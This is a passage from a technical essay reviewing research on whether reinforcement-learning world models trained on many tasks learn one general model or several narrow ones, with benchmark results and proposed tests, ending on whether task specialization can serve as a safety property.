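- All tasks use the same policy network and the same final transformer.
- Groups of similar tasks share an image encoder and decoder, the networks that predict the next internal state and the reward, and a value network. There are 12 groups for the 26 Atari games.
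- Each Atari game uses three of 12 expert transformers. The router chooses them from the task's label, so every input from a game passes through the same experts at any given stage of training.

The system forms the groups after a short warm-up by comparing the tasks' gradients. Another loss term trains the model to identify the current task from its internal state, which helps keep the tasks distinct.

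On the Atari benchmark, MoW averaged 110.4% of human performance, with a median of 37.7%. Zhang and colleagues reran STORM separately on each game and got a mean of about 114% and a median of 42.5%, but the separate models' files were twice as large in total as MoW's. MoW scored much higher than ScaleZero, but STORM also scored much higher than single-task UniZero, so the gap is weak evidence about how the systems share knowledge. On the 50 robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, MoW succeeded 74.5% of the time using images alone.

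Plain STORM, given task labels and trained on many games at once, failed to learn effectively. Separate image encoders didn't solve the problem, and the model's predictions of what would happen next remained poor. The images it generated also mixed up one game with another. Removing MoW's shared transformer lowered its scores modestly, and removing its experts lowered them much more.

For Atari, most of the benefit came from the separate parts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the games having little structure in common, as we would expect of 26 environments with different dynamics. This result doesn't show whether a network would divide its knowledge in the same way if one environment had 26 rewards. Meta-World would be a better test of this because all its tasks use the same robot arm, although the objects differ.

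### Whether larger networks remove interference

These results may mean that a network keeps several narrow models, which interfere with each other when it has no way to keep them separate. Interference could also be an engineering fault, in which case a large enough or well enough trained network would learn one model for everything.

Some evidence supports the second interpretation. In *UniZero*, increasing the transformer from four layers to eight and then twelve sped up learning on all eight games. SimNorm prevented the later collapse without separating the games. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025), a simple network on Meta-World outperformed architectures designed for multi-task learning once it had as many parameters as they did. Large networks lost some of their ability to keep learning when trained on few tasks, but retained it when trained on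 more. The agents in this second paper were model-free, so its results concern how well they learned to act.

In *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from size. They used recorded data to train transformers to choose actions in up to 160 control tasks. A network with 1.5 million parameters scored 82 on 10 tasks and 61 on 160. One with 173 million parameters scored 72 on 160 tasks, so a network more than a hundred times larger recovered only about half of the loss. In their tests, performance did not improve meaningfully beyond about 20 million parameters.

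Adding experts didn't help much either when Kong and colleagues trained the whole network together. Conflict was even higher inside the experts than in the ordinary layers they supplemented. Performance improved substantially only when they assigned groups of tasks to particular experts and trained the shared network, the experts and the router in separate stages. These networks also had no world model, but the result suggests that neither a larger network nor a router reliably removes interference.

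Even if larger networks did remove interference between tasks, they might not have learned one model, because a larger network also has more room for separate models. Mixture-of-experts layers reduce interference largely by keeping tasks apart, so their success is, if anything, a reason to expect several models. But interference doesn't prove that an agent has learned several models, since two tasks can share an accurate model of the dynamics and still require conflicting actions.

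This last possibility makes gradient conflict hard to use as evidence. A walker's standing and running tasks should share the same dynamics but have different values and policies. Pu and colleagues calculate conflict from the whole loss, which combines all three. Measuring conflict separately for each term would show whether any of it comes from the dynamics.

### A test for separate models

A more direct test would use the part of the model learned for one task to plan for another task's reward in the same environment. On the ring, we could train a network on the position and lamp rewards, giving it task labels and using only MuZero's training targets, so that no separate prediction loss trains it to predict the lamp. We would then freeze the network, keep the label on "position", and train a new predictor of the lamp reward on the internal states that arise under this label. Finally, we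 would have the agent use this predictor to plan for a lit lamp.

As in the earlier example, the agent would earn 8.90 if the position task used a full model of the ring and 4.45 if it used the dead-switch model. If the same network doesn't earn 8.90 under the "lamp" label, it hasn't learned the switch at all. We would also need to test an agent trained only on position, because its model might retain the lamp by accident. If the position part of the model did better after joint training than after training alone, we could conclude that the second task had broadened the first task's model.

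Repeating the test with networks of different sizes would help to separate the two interpretations. If separate models are a flaw that disappears in larger networks, the score under the "position" label should rise towards 8.90 as the network grows. If the score stays near 4.45 while the agent plays both training tasks perfectly, the narrow models remain separate. Pu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues report how well their agents perform each task, but those results can't distinguish between the two cases.

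Researchers can also check whether two tasks use the same weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and learned a mask that removed as many weights as possible while preserving one task. They tried this on networks that had learned to add two pairs of numbers, with different inputs and outputs for each pair. One set of weights for addition would have been enough, but the networks had learned addition twice. In one type of network, removing the weights needed for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%.

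Across their experiments, sharing between tasks depended more on whether the tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same calculation. Because ScaleZero has separate encoders and output networks for the control tasks, it may have learned the walker's physics three times, even though one model would have served all three walker tasks.

Masks are less useful for the ring's position and lamp tasks. A single full model could store movement and the switch in different weights, and a mask for the position task would then remove the switch even though the agent had only one model. Masks work better for tasks that need the same knowledge, such as standing and running. If the weights needed for standing also predict the walker's movements accurately while it runs, the two tasks probably share a model.

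The reward swap would also work for the walker if the part of ScaleZero used for standing planned for the running reward. Because ScaleZero also has a latent prediction loss, we would need to compare it with an agent trained only on standing, with the same losses and comparable data.

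## Whether a model trained on many tasks works for new ones

The tests so far swapped rewards between tasks that the agent had trained on. A harder test gives the agent a reward function it never saw in training. An agent that succeeds on such a reward in a familiar environment shows task generalization. Failure would suggest that the agent's model is still narrow despite training on many tasks.

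But an agent can fail this test even with a perfect model. Suppose an agent on the ring knows the true dynamics, has trained only on the reward for position 0, and now receives a reward for a lit lamp. If it isn't told about the change, it will keep pressing the switch at position 0, which turns the lamp on and off. Starting there with the lamp off, it earns 4.71, hardly more than the 4.45 of an agent that uses the dead-switch model and picks actions at random. To do better, it would have to explore to find out what the new reward depends on. Even then, its planner might be too weak to find the right actions.

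An agent with a narrow model can also pass a test on a new task. A reward for position 2 is new to an agent trained on position 0, but the agent can earn it even if its model leaves out the lamp. And if the agent continues to train on the new task, it may learn whatever its old model lacked.

### MuZero on unfamiliar robot tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) is an early direct test of MuZero. It used the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, which has one benchmark with 10 training tasks and another with 45. Each benchmark tests the agent on tasks outside the training set.

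The agents learned from images for 50 million frames. They received no label for the task, but they saw the last 15 images and their past rewards, which gave them some chance of working out what to do. The researchers measured how often the agents completed the new tasks, first with no further training (a zero-shot test) and then after 10 million frames of further training on those tasks (fine-tuning).

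They also tested MuZero with three additional losses: reconstruction, latent prediction, and a contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell the true next observations from unrelated ones. For comparison, they built a Q-learning agent that resembled MuZero as closely as possible but learned action values and did not plan. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | 10 training tasks | New tasks, zero-shot | New tasks, fine-tuned | 45 training tasks | New tasks, zero-shot | New tasks, fine-tuned |
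|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 97.6 | 26.5 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 17.7 | 76.7 |
| MuZero + reconstruction | 97.8 | 25.0 | 97.5 | 74.9 | 18.5 | 81.7 |
| MuZero + latent prediction | 82.5 | 17.8 | 51.3 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 77.2 |
| MuZero + contrastive loss | 78.1 | 17.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 77.3 |
| Q-learning | 85.2 | 6.8 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 10.8 | 78.1 |

MuZero nearly mastered its ten training tasks but completed new ones only about a quarter of the time. With 45 training tasks, it did worse on both the training tasks and the new ones. This doesn't show that more tasks harm generalization, because the same total amount of experience was spread across more tasks. The agent received about 1.1 million frames per task on average, compared with 5 million when there were ten, and had not fully learned the 45 tasks. The ten-task and 45-task benchmarks also use different test tasks, and each figure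 is a median of only two or three runs.

The high scores after fine-tuning are weak evidence of how broad the original model was. The Q-learning agent, which does no planning, reached 78.1% after training on 45 tasks, slightly more than MuZero. MuZero did learn the new tasks faster than an agent trained from scratch, but Anand and colleagues describe this as only weak positive transfer.

They suggest several reasons why so little transferred:

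- The agent gathered its data while pursuing the training tasks, so the data may not have been enough to learn an accurate model of everything else.
- The training signals came from particular tasks, so the model may have overrepresented the features those tasks needed. Value-equivalent models may therefore be poorly suited to task generalization.
- During fine-tuning, the agent still had to discover the new reward, and exploration may have been the main bottleneck.
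- Fifteen images may have been too short a memory for working out the task.

Only the explanation about task-specific training signals concerns narrowness. The reconstruction loss doesn't depend on the rewards, so adding it partly tests this explanation. Doing so barely changed zero-shot success, and the other two losses lowered it, although all three improved MuZero's scores on unseen levels of procedurally generated games. A narrow loss was therefore probably not the only obstacle, since an agent that doesn't know which object to move gains little from a model that can reconstruct every object on the table.

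Results from meta-learning, which trains agents to adapt quickly to new tasks, also suggest that discovering the reward matters. Anand and colleagues quote published success rates of 32 to 40% for two meta-learning methods on new tasks, after a small amount of experience with each task. One of the methods, MAML, succeeded almost as often on new tasks (39.9%) as on its 45 training tasks (40.7%). These figures aren't directly comparable with MuZero's, because the meta-learning agents trained for about eight times as long, observed the state directly and could practise on the new tasks before the test.

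### Where MuZero's model is accurate

A new reward usually calls for new behaviour, and MuZero's value errors tend to be larger for new behaviour. He et al. measured these errors by comparing the total reward that trained models predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward from carrying out the same actions in the real environment.

When the agent's own policy chose the actions, the model's error was close to zero over short horizons but grew over longer ones, even within the five or ten steps that the model had trained on. The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose it, and found that the error was larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft, models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the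 better policies that the same agents learned later. An agent with such a model can't easily find a better policy by planning, because the model may not give that policy a high value.

He and colleagues tested this directly by changing how MuZero searches. Normally a policy prior, the network's estimate of which moves are promising, guides the tree search. In the unguided version, the search started with no preference between moves. In both versions, they replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so the results depended more on the model.

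| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Steps the model predicted in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Length of the ranked action sequences | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning horizon in the search test | 16 | 128 | 32 |
| Search without the policy prior | Works to some degree | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| Search with the policy prior | Better than the prior alone | Better than the prior alone | No better than the prior alone |

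Even in Cart Pole, unguided search did much worse with the learned model than with the true dynamics. The policy prior helps partly by keeping the search among actions the agent already favours, where the model is more accurate. In a Cart Pole test of this explanation, the simulated paths had smaller value errors with the prior than without it.

On a new task, the same protection can hurt, because the prior still favours moves that were good for the old reward and the search may hardly consider the moves that the new one requires. On the ring, an agent trained on position 0 has a strong prior for pressing the switch there. If it then receives the lamp reward, it should stop pressing once the lamp is lit, but a short search might mostly look at further presses. Removing the prior would let the search consider other actions, but the model's predictions for those actions are the least reliable.

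These errors concern the same reward that the model trained on, so they are not narrowness as defined here. They arise at least partly because the data rarely include unfamiliar behaviour. Some of MuZero's difficulty with new robot tasks may have the same cause. If so, a richer loss alone would not have removed that part of the difficulty. He et al. expect that models trained with reconstruction or latent prediction losses might generalize better when data are scarce, but they tested only agents without such losses.

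### Exploring before any task is set

If the problem is data gathered for old tasks, an agent could explore before it receives its tasks. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, using a version of MuZero with an added latent prediction loss.

During exploration, the agent received no task reward but earned a bonus for unfamiliar observations. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The prediction error tends to be large for observations unlike those the agent has already seen. After exploration, the researchers removed the bonus and fine-tuned the agent on task rewards in three environments.

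The clearest benefit was in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting materials and making tools. The agent scored 16.4 after 150 million steps of exploration and one million of fine-tuning, compared with 4.4 when trained from scratch for one million steps. The score gives extra weight to rare achievements. The gap partly reflects a weak baseline, since DreamerV3 scored 14.5 without an exploration phase.

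Walker and colleagues also reset parts of the explored agent before fine-tuning it in Crafter. Resetting the dynamics function lowered performance, so the agent had evidently used what it had learned about the environment. Resetting the policy as well lowered performance further, but resetting the reward and value predictors made no apparent difference. The learned policy therefore helped too, even though the agent had learned it without any of the later tasks.

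Of the three environments, RoboDesk comes closest to changing only the reward. A robot arm works at a desk with the same objects throughout, and the researchers fine-tuned the agent separately on each of nine tasks. Exploration made learning faster than starting from scratch, especially on difficult tasks such as lifting a block, but did not raise the final success rate.

In the ten-task version of Meta-World, the agent that had explored beforehand had only a small advantage over an agent trained from scratch, and only for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. Walker and colleagues think this is because the test tasks contain objects that the training tasks lack. The agent can still use what it learned about how the arm moves, but perhaps not what it learned about the old objects. MuZero's earlier score of 26.5% therefore understates how well the agent might have done on a new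 reward in a fully familiar environment, because it faced unfamiliar objects as well as unfamiliar rewards.

Exploration separates the model from the task rewards, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of data from the effect of reward. The exploration bonus is itself a reward that MuZero learned to predict and plan for, and it can depend on anything the agent observes. In the ring example, it would depend on the lamp as well as the position. The agent that explored therefore had both broader data and broader training targets, and either could have improved its model.

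### Telling the agent about the new task

An agent doesn't have to discover a new reward by trial and error if someone describes the task to it. Obando-Ceron and colleagues gave two agents, MR.Q and Newt, written instructions describing their tasks. They trained both agents on 200 tasks for 10 million steps in total, then tested them on 28 held-out tasks. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

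| Steps of fine-tuning on each new task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Even with instructions and 200 training tasks, both agents did poorly on the new tasks at first. This is probably partly because they had trained for an average of only 50,000 steps per task, so they probably hadn't mastered the old tasks either. During fine-tuning, they then got up to four times as much experience on each new task as on a typical training task. Their later scores may therefore reflect what they learned during fine-tuning more than what they learned from the first 200 tasks. An agent trained from scratch on the new tasks would help separate the two, but only MR.Q and Newt were compared. The new tasks also span several domains, so the results don't show how well the agents handle a change of reward alone.

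MR.Q started higher than Newt and finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks, even though it doesn't plan with a model. Neither agent's zero-shot score directly measures what its model contains. An agent can do well on a new task because its policy responds sensibly to an unfamiliar instruction. Newt's planner relies on a reward predictor that also has to interpret the instruction, and a wrong reward prediction will produce a wrong plan even when the model predicts the dynamics perfectly.

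A stricter test would compare models trained on different sets of tasks, using the new task's true reward. Hansen and Wang's dataset provides much of what is needed for this: 427 hours of video from 210 tasks, ten of them held out, with recorded actions and rewards and a working simulator for every task.

### When planning beats imitation

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) examines how a shared model helps an agent that can evaluate the rewards of new tasks. In the paper's main theorem, all tasks have the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. An imitation learner copies expert demonstrations for each task. A planner explores the environment, estimates the dynamics, and plans for whichever reward it receives.

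With K training episodes, the planner's shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K on every task, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, there are problems on which the average shortfall is at least proportional to

min(H, H|S||C| / K),

where H is the length of an episode, |S| the number of states and |C| the number of tasks. The difference arises because the planner can use each observed transition for every task, whereas a demonstration only shows what to do in one.

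With few tasks, imitation can still need less data. The theorem guarantees an advantage for planning only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly H⁴|S||A|/ε, where |A| is the number of actions and ε is the acceptable shortfall. For the ring, with episodes of ten steps and a shortfall of 1, this threshold is 160,000 tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. In practice, planning could have the advantage with far fewer tasks, because the calculation compares a guarantee for the planner with the worst case for imitation.

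The planner also has to know the reward for each task. If it had to learn every reward separately, it would face the same penalty for additional tasks as the imitation learner. A second theorem covers rewards that are unknown but follow a simple formula based on known features of the task. Even then, the best action can switch back and forth many times as the task changes. A planner can learn the formula and work out the best action for each task, but a policy has to represent all the switches, and some classes of policy can't do so no matter how much data they are trained on.

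These theorems explain why a full model would be useful for many tasks, but they don't show that training on many tasks produces one. The planner learns the dynamics by choosing where to explore, and its guarantee doesn't improve as the number of tasks grows.

The robot system that accompanies the theory uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to propose movements. A video world model predicts what each movement would look like, and the vision-language model uses these predictions to revise the plan and choose between alternatives. Zhang and colleagues compared this system with an otherwise similar planner without predictions, and with π0.5, a policy trained largely by imitation. The table gives success rates in percent.

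| Test | Full system | Without predictions | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of two familiar tasks | 72.0 | 42.0 | 9.6 |
| Familiar tasks with objects in new places | 82.0 | 37.7 | 1.7 |
| New tasks in simulation | 78.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| New tasks on a real robot | 65.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The most useful comparison is with the planner that had no predictions, because it shows how much the world model adds when the agent already knows its goal. For the new tasks, however, the researchers first trained the world model on recordings from the new environment, 50 in simulation and ten of failed attempts on the real robot. The model had no such recordings for the new layouts or the combined tasks, so those results are better evidence that a model can be reused without further training. But the model started as a general video generator and learned to predict images from recorded actions, so task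 rewards can't explain its breadth.

### Transfer to an unseen environment

Kotb, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *DreamFormer*, argue that a world model becomes specific to a task when it learns to predict reward or when its data is gathered by a policy trained for that task. They avoided both by training a model without a reward predictor on recordings of people freely operating a robot arm. The model learned to reconstruct the images and predict its own next internal state. They then trained a policy inside the model, rewarding it for staying close to the recorded behaviour.

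In the CALVIN benchmark, a robot arm at a desk tries to follow five instructions in a row. After training on three desks, DreamFormer completed an average of 1.30 instructions on a fourth desk with a different colour and layout. HULC, which imitates the recorded actions directly, completed 0.67. When the training data included the fourth desk, the two scored about the same, with 3.11 for DreamFormer and 3.06 for HULC. Without that desk in training, DreamFormer therefore kept 42% of its score and HULC kept 22%.

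This tests a new environment rather than a new task, since the instructions were of familiar kinds. The comparison with HULC also doesn't isolate the effect of the world model, because the two systems train their policies differently. In a test on a single desk, Kotb and colleagues kept the world model but trained the policy by direct imitation on the imagined sequences instead of by practice for reward. The average number of instructions completed fell from 2.44 to 1.70, so the way the policy learns matters a lot. They also didn't train a version of the model with task rewards, which would have tested their argument about reward prediction more directly.

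GR-1, which first learned from a large collection of videos, did much better on the unseen desk. It completed 3.06 instructions, or 73% of the 4.21 it completed when its training included that desk. GR-1 learns to predict future images along with its actions, but it doesn't practise inside a separate world model. Its result suggests that broad earlier data can help at least as much as keeping task rewards out of the model, although the two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate either effect.

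## Training in varied and open-ended environments

Most of the earlier tests changed only the reward, so everything the agent had learned about the dynamics stayed true. An unfamiliar desk changes the environment, which makes some of that knowledge false, and the agent has to know which part.

### What an agent must know to adapt

Suppose the ring also has a buzzer that sounds exactly when the lamp is lit. Either the lamp's circuit drives the buzzer, or the buzzer's circuit drives the lamp. As long as the ring stays as it is, the agent doesn't need to know which. Pressing the switch in the dark produces both light and noise nine times in ten, and knowing this is enough to plan for any goal about either of them. But the direction matters if someone jams the buzzer, because the switch will then light the lamp only if the lamp drives the buzzer and not the other way around.

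Richens and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, with two variables X and Y that change at the same moment. The transition probabilities give the likelihood of each combination of X and Y, and almost any probabilities are compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X. The researchers infer that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

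The inference relies on an earlier theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision, knows what has changed in its environment, and must decide well after every change in a large set. A change might fix a variable at a value, shift its value, or do either with some probability. For almost all environments, the agent's decisions under these changes determine a causal model, which specifies which variables directly affect one another and the probabilities involved.

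The proof extracts this model much as the either-or goals did. Suppose the lamp is lit with probability 0.7, and the agent bets on whether it is lit without seeing the lamp or the buzzer. We tell the agent that someone will force the lamp off with probability q, which reduces the chance of light to 0.7(1 − q). A good agent switches its bet from "lit" to "dark" when q passes 0.29, and we can calculate the 0.7 from that switching point. We then repeat the test with the buzzer jammed. If the switching point is the same, the buzzer doesn't affect the lamp. If the agent bets on "dark" from the start, the buzzer drives the lamp. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to its shortfall, and we may miss weak causal links.

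Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find a good policy for any objective defined on the model's variables. So in principle, training on one reward in enough environments could prepare an agent for many other rewards.

However, the theorem only covers variables that affect the agent's reward, so "strictly more knowledge" is true only of those variables. If the lamp drives the buzzer, the agent can bet perfectly on the lamp under every change without knowing anything about the buzzer. An agent rewarded for its position can likewise adapt to every change without modeling the lamp, although an agent that can achieve every goal on the original ring must model it.

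The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which excludes the ring and most other settings in which agents plan. Richens and Everitt expect a similar result to hold without this assumption. They also point out that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't guarantee that training will produce one, because the training data may not contain the necessary information. For example, an agent that has only seen the lamp and the buzzer go on and off together can't tell which one causes the other to go on and off.

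Varied environments can still make a model broader by connecting things that were separate. If one training ring in a hundred has a door that the lamp opens, the lamp affects the position reward on that ring. But an agent that can see the door might learn about the lamp only for rings with a door.

### Generated levels

Anand and colleagues studied varied environments using the 16 arcade-style games of Procgen. A game's randomly generated levels differ in layout and appearance but have the same rules and kind of reward. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames and then played new levels. The table gives their average scores, scaled from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest possible).

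| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a value-equivalent model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero + reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero + contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero + latent prediction | 0.64 |

Learning a model helped even when the agent didn't plan with it, and the extra losses helped further. But on new robot-arm tasks, the same losses brought no benefit before further training.

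The extra losses barely improved MuZero's score on new levels when it trained on 10 levels, but improved it a lot when it trained on 100 or more. This may be because a network can memorize ten levels and predict what comes next without learning rules that hold in other levels. Among agents with equal training scores, those trained with the extra losses generally did better on new levels, so the losses also seem to have done more than speed up learning.

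To see what MuZero's hidden state contained, Anand and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw the game screen from it, without letting this training change the hidden state. In the game Chaser, the drawings showed the player's position precisely for the current step, but not when the model predicted five steps ahead. When MuZero was trained with the reconstruction loss, the position stayed accurate over several steps.

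Unlike the lamp, the player's position affects the reward, so a value-equivalent model should include it. When MuZero lost it, MuZero had failed to learn something its task required, which isn't narrowness in the sense used here. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex, varied environments, reward alone may be too weak a signal to teach even the dynamics that matter for reward. The drawings are only examples from two games, though, and the network that produced them may have missed information that MuZero could use.

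### Billions of tasks in XLand

Procgen varies the layout but keeps the rules. DeepMind's XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world, varies the rules and the goals as well. When a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a typical rule might replace them with a purple cube. The agent can't always see the rules and may have to discover them by experiment.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA on a pool of 25 billion XLand tasks, which combined 50,000 layouts with 500,000 sets of goals and rules. The tasks therefore varied in both environment and reward. AdA's model, much like MuZero's, predicts only rewards, values and actions, up to four steps ahead. It was trained without a reconstruction or latent prediction loss, although early in training AdA also learned to imitate the actions of a smaller agent.

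AdA then attempted 1,000 new tasks, several times each, with its network weights fixed. On more than 80% of them, it scored higher when it had more attempts, because it could remember what it had found out earlier. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. Training on 25 billion tasks led to higher test scores than training on 200 million, and the difference was greater for a larger network.

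AdA's results are some of the best evidence that rewards alone can produce broad competence. When the rules differ from task to task, no fixed set of transition probabilities is right for all of them, so AdA must have learned how to find out the rules. A rule that doesn't matter for one goal may be essential for another, so over billions of tasks, training rewards the agent for learning how to discover every kind of rule.

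But the benefit of variety depended on which tasks AdA trained on. AdA failed a hand-designed task that human players could do, in which the player has to use one object to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA also did much worse when it trained on tasks picked at random than when a program selected tasks at the edge of its ability. Bauer and colleagues measured only AdA's performance, so we can't tell from their results whether its model includes anything that none of its goals depended on.

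### Recorded play in Minecraft

Minecraft is an open world in which players dig, build, craft tools and fight monsters. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds by playing the game, and Hafner and colleagues report that every agent they trained found some within 100 million steps. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its successor, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of video of people playing, together with their mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 did not play the game during training.

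The model was trained in three stages. First, it learned to reconstruct video frames and predict the next ones, without rewards. Next, it continued to predict video while also learning to predict actions and rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, the agent practised inside the model, whose main network no longer changed. Most of the model's breadth therefore came from recorded data, and task rewards could affect its predictions only in the second stage.

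Two features of the second stage limited even that effect. The part of the network that predicts video had no access to the task label, so it couldn't learn a separate model for each task. The video loss also used only recordings sampled evenly from the whole dataset, not the extra recordings of players completing tasks. Hafner and colleagues did this because a model trained mostly on successful attempts might predict success too often.

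To test the model, a person played inside it and tried to complete 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat. The person succeeded at 14, compared with five in the best earlier model tested. Boats have little to do with finding diamonds, so this is direct evidence that the model learned more than a reward for diamonds would require. The model still made mistakes, such as showing inventory items that were unclear or changed over time, and its memory covered only 9.6 seconds. The agent that practised inside it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found diamonds in 0.7%.

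Hafner and colleagues also tested whether the model's knowledge extended beyond its data. Minecraft has two other regions, the Nether and the End, which look very different from the ordinary Overworld. The researchers trained a model on video from all three but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld. They measured how much being given the actions improved its predictions in the other two. Depending on the measure, the improvement was 76% or 80% of what a model trained with all the actions achieved.

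The model had therefore learned something general about what actions do. But each prediction covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds. Much of what a player does in that time is turning and walking, which work much the same everywhere. The model also needed video of the new regions, and it predicted the Nether poorly when the researchers left out the Nether footage.

### Where a model of 200 tasks is wrong

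A model trained on even more varied data can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Hansen and Wang used Dreamer 4's design for the model they trained on 200 control tasks, and they describe three kinds of *hallucination*, meaning predictions that look plausible but don't match the environment:

- The model may misread the current image. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it can put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
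- It may ignore the agent's actions and simply predict a likely-looking video.
- Its predictions may drift into impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang measured how accurately the model could reproduce a single image from familiar tasks and from ten tasks it had never seen. It scored about 38 decibels on the familiar tasks and 17 on the new ones. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means the squared error was roughly a hundred times larger on the new tasks. The new images weren't unusually difficult, since the best of four image encoders trained on far larger collections scored about 36 on both sets. The model's predictions of what would happen next in the new tasks were much less accurate than repeating the last real frame.

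Fifty recordings of each new task were enough to raise the image score to between 35 and 38. The improvement required retraining the image encoder. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the part that predicts the next state, its predictions were still far worse than a repeated frame.

The type of recording also affected where the model became accurate. The table gives the improvement over repeating the last frame, in decibels.

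| Recordings used for retraining | Tested on expert play | Tested on equal parts expert and human play |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agent | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Human player | 2.2 | 3.9 |

Models trained on human play predicted human play better, and models trained on expert play were slightly ahead on expert play.

More accurate images didn't always make the model more useful for planning. Before retraining, an agent that planned with the model scored 0.28 on the new tasks, compared with 0.12 for random actions. Retraining on recordings of an agent doing nothing made the images far more accurate but lowered the planning score to 0.16. Such recordings don't show the effects of actions and probably contain few rewards, so retraining on them may also have made the model's reward predictions worse. Each score is an average over only three episodes per task.

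Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their retraining experiments support this, but a second test is less clear. They checked how well various measures predicted when the model would ignore actions and when it would do no better than a repeated frame. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of frames per task was nearly useless, at 0.60 for the first failure and 0.53 for the second, so the amount of video is a poor measure of coverage. Distance from the nearest training examples did better, at 0.81 and 0.73. But the amount of movement in the scene, which isn't a measure of coverage, predicted the first failure about as well (0.80) and the second much better (0.93). The second score may be high partly because a repeated frame is hard to beat when little is moving.

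They also trained models of only one size, 350 million parameters, and acknowledge that the findings may not hold for models with billions. A larger model might predict more accurately in situations missing from its data.

### Whether exploration can fill the gaps

Open-ended training differs from training on fixed recordings because the agent can keep collecting data. Hansen and Wang had an agent seek out situations where the model's internal signals suggested that the model was wrong. Retraining on 50 of these episodes per task raised the planning score on the new tasks to 0.33, close to the 0.36 from expert or human recordings. An agent can therefore find many of its model's gaps without being told where they are.

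An agent that seeks reward may avoid those gaps instead. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes an agent for a battle game with ten heroes that practised only inside a learned model. When playing one of the two sides, it won 70% of real games against the game's built-in opponent. It won by moving between lanes and attacking towers, which the model represented well, rather than through stuns, timed heals and sudden kills, which the model represented poorly. Repeatedly retraining the model on new games raised the win rate by about nine percentage points. But an agent that avoids part of a game will tend to collect less data about it, so the remaining gaps may close slowly.

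The evidence so far suggests that open-ended training produces a model that is accurate around the situations in its data, but incomplete. For an agent like AdA, which learns only from rewards, values and actions, a situation also has to matter to some goal for the model to capture it. Models can generalize further where the same rules apply. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues for a single general model on the grounds that all tasks take place in one world with one set of physical laws. The Nether experiment shows that some knowledge carries over this way.

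The size of the environment also affects how complete a model can become. On the ring, an agent that explores and trains on a reconstruction loss would soon have tried both actions many times in all eight states, so its model could be nearly perfect. Minecraft's worlds are infinite, so an agent could never see all of them, and its model could be complete only if the rules it had learned also held in the places it hadn't seen.

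## Whether task specialization can count as a safety property

A world model tends to become accurate about what its data and training signals cover. A developer could therefore try to make an agent safer by training it for one job on data about that job, and relying on its world model being inaccurate about everything else. Several proposals for safer AI depend on something like this, although they define "narrow" differently.

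### Three proposals and a legal definition

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes replacing the idea of a single superintelligent agent with a large collection of AI services, each built for a bounded task. Much of the safety comes from optimization. An efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Off-task knowledge and skills use computation, so if the developer penalizes computation, a well-optimized system will lack them. The developer can narrow the system further by setting the penalty above the real price of computation.

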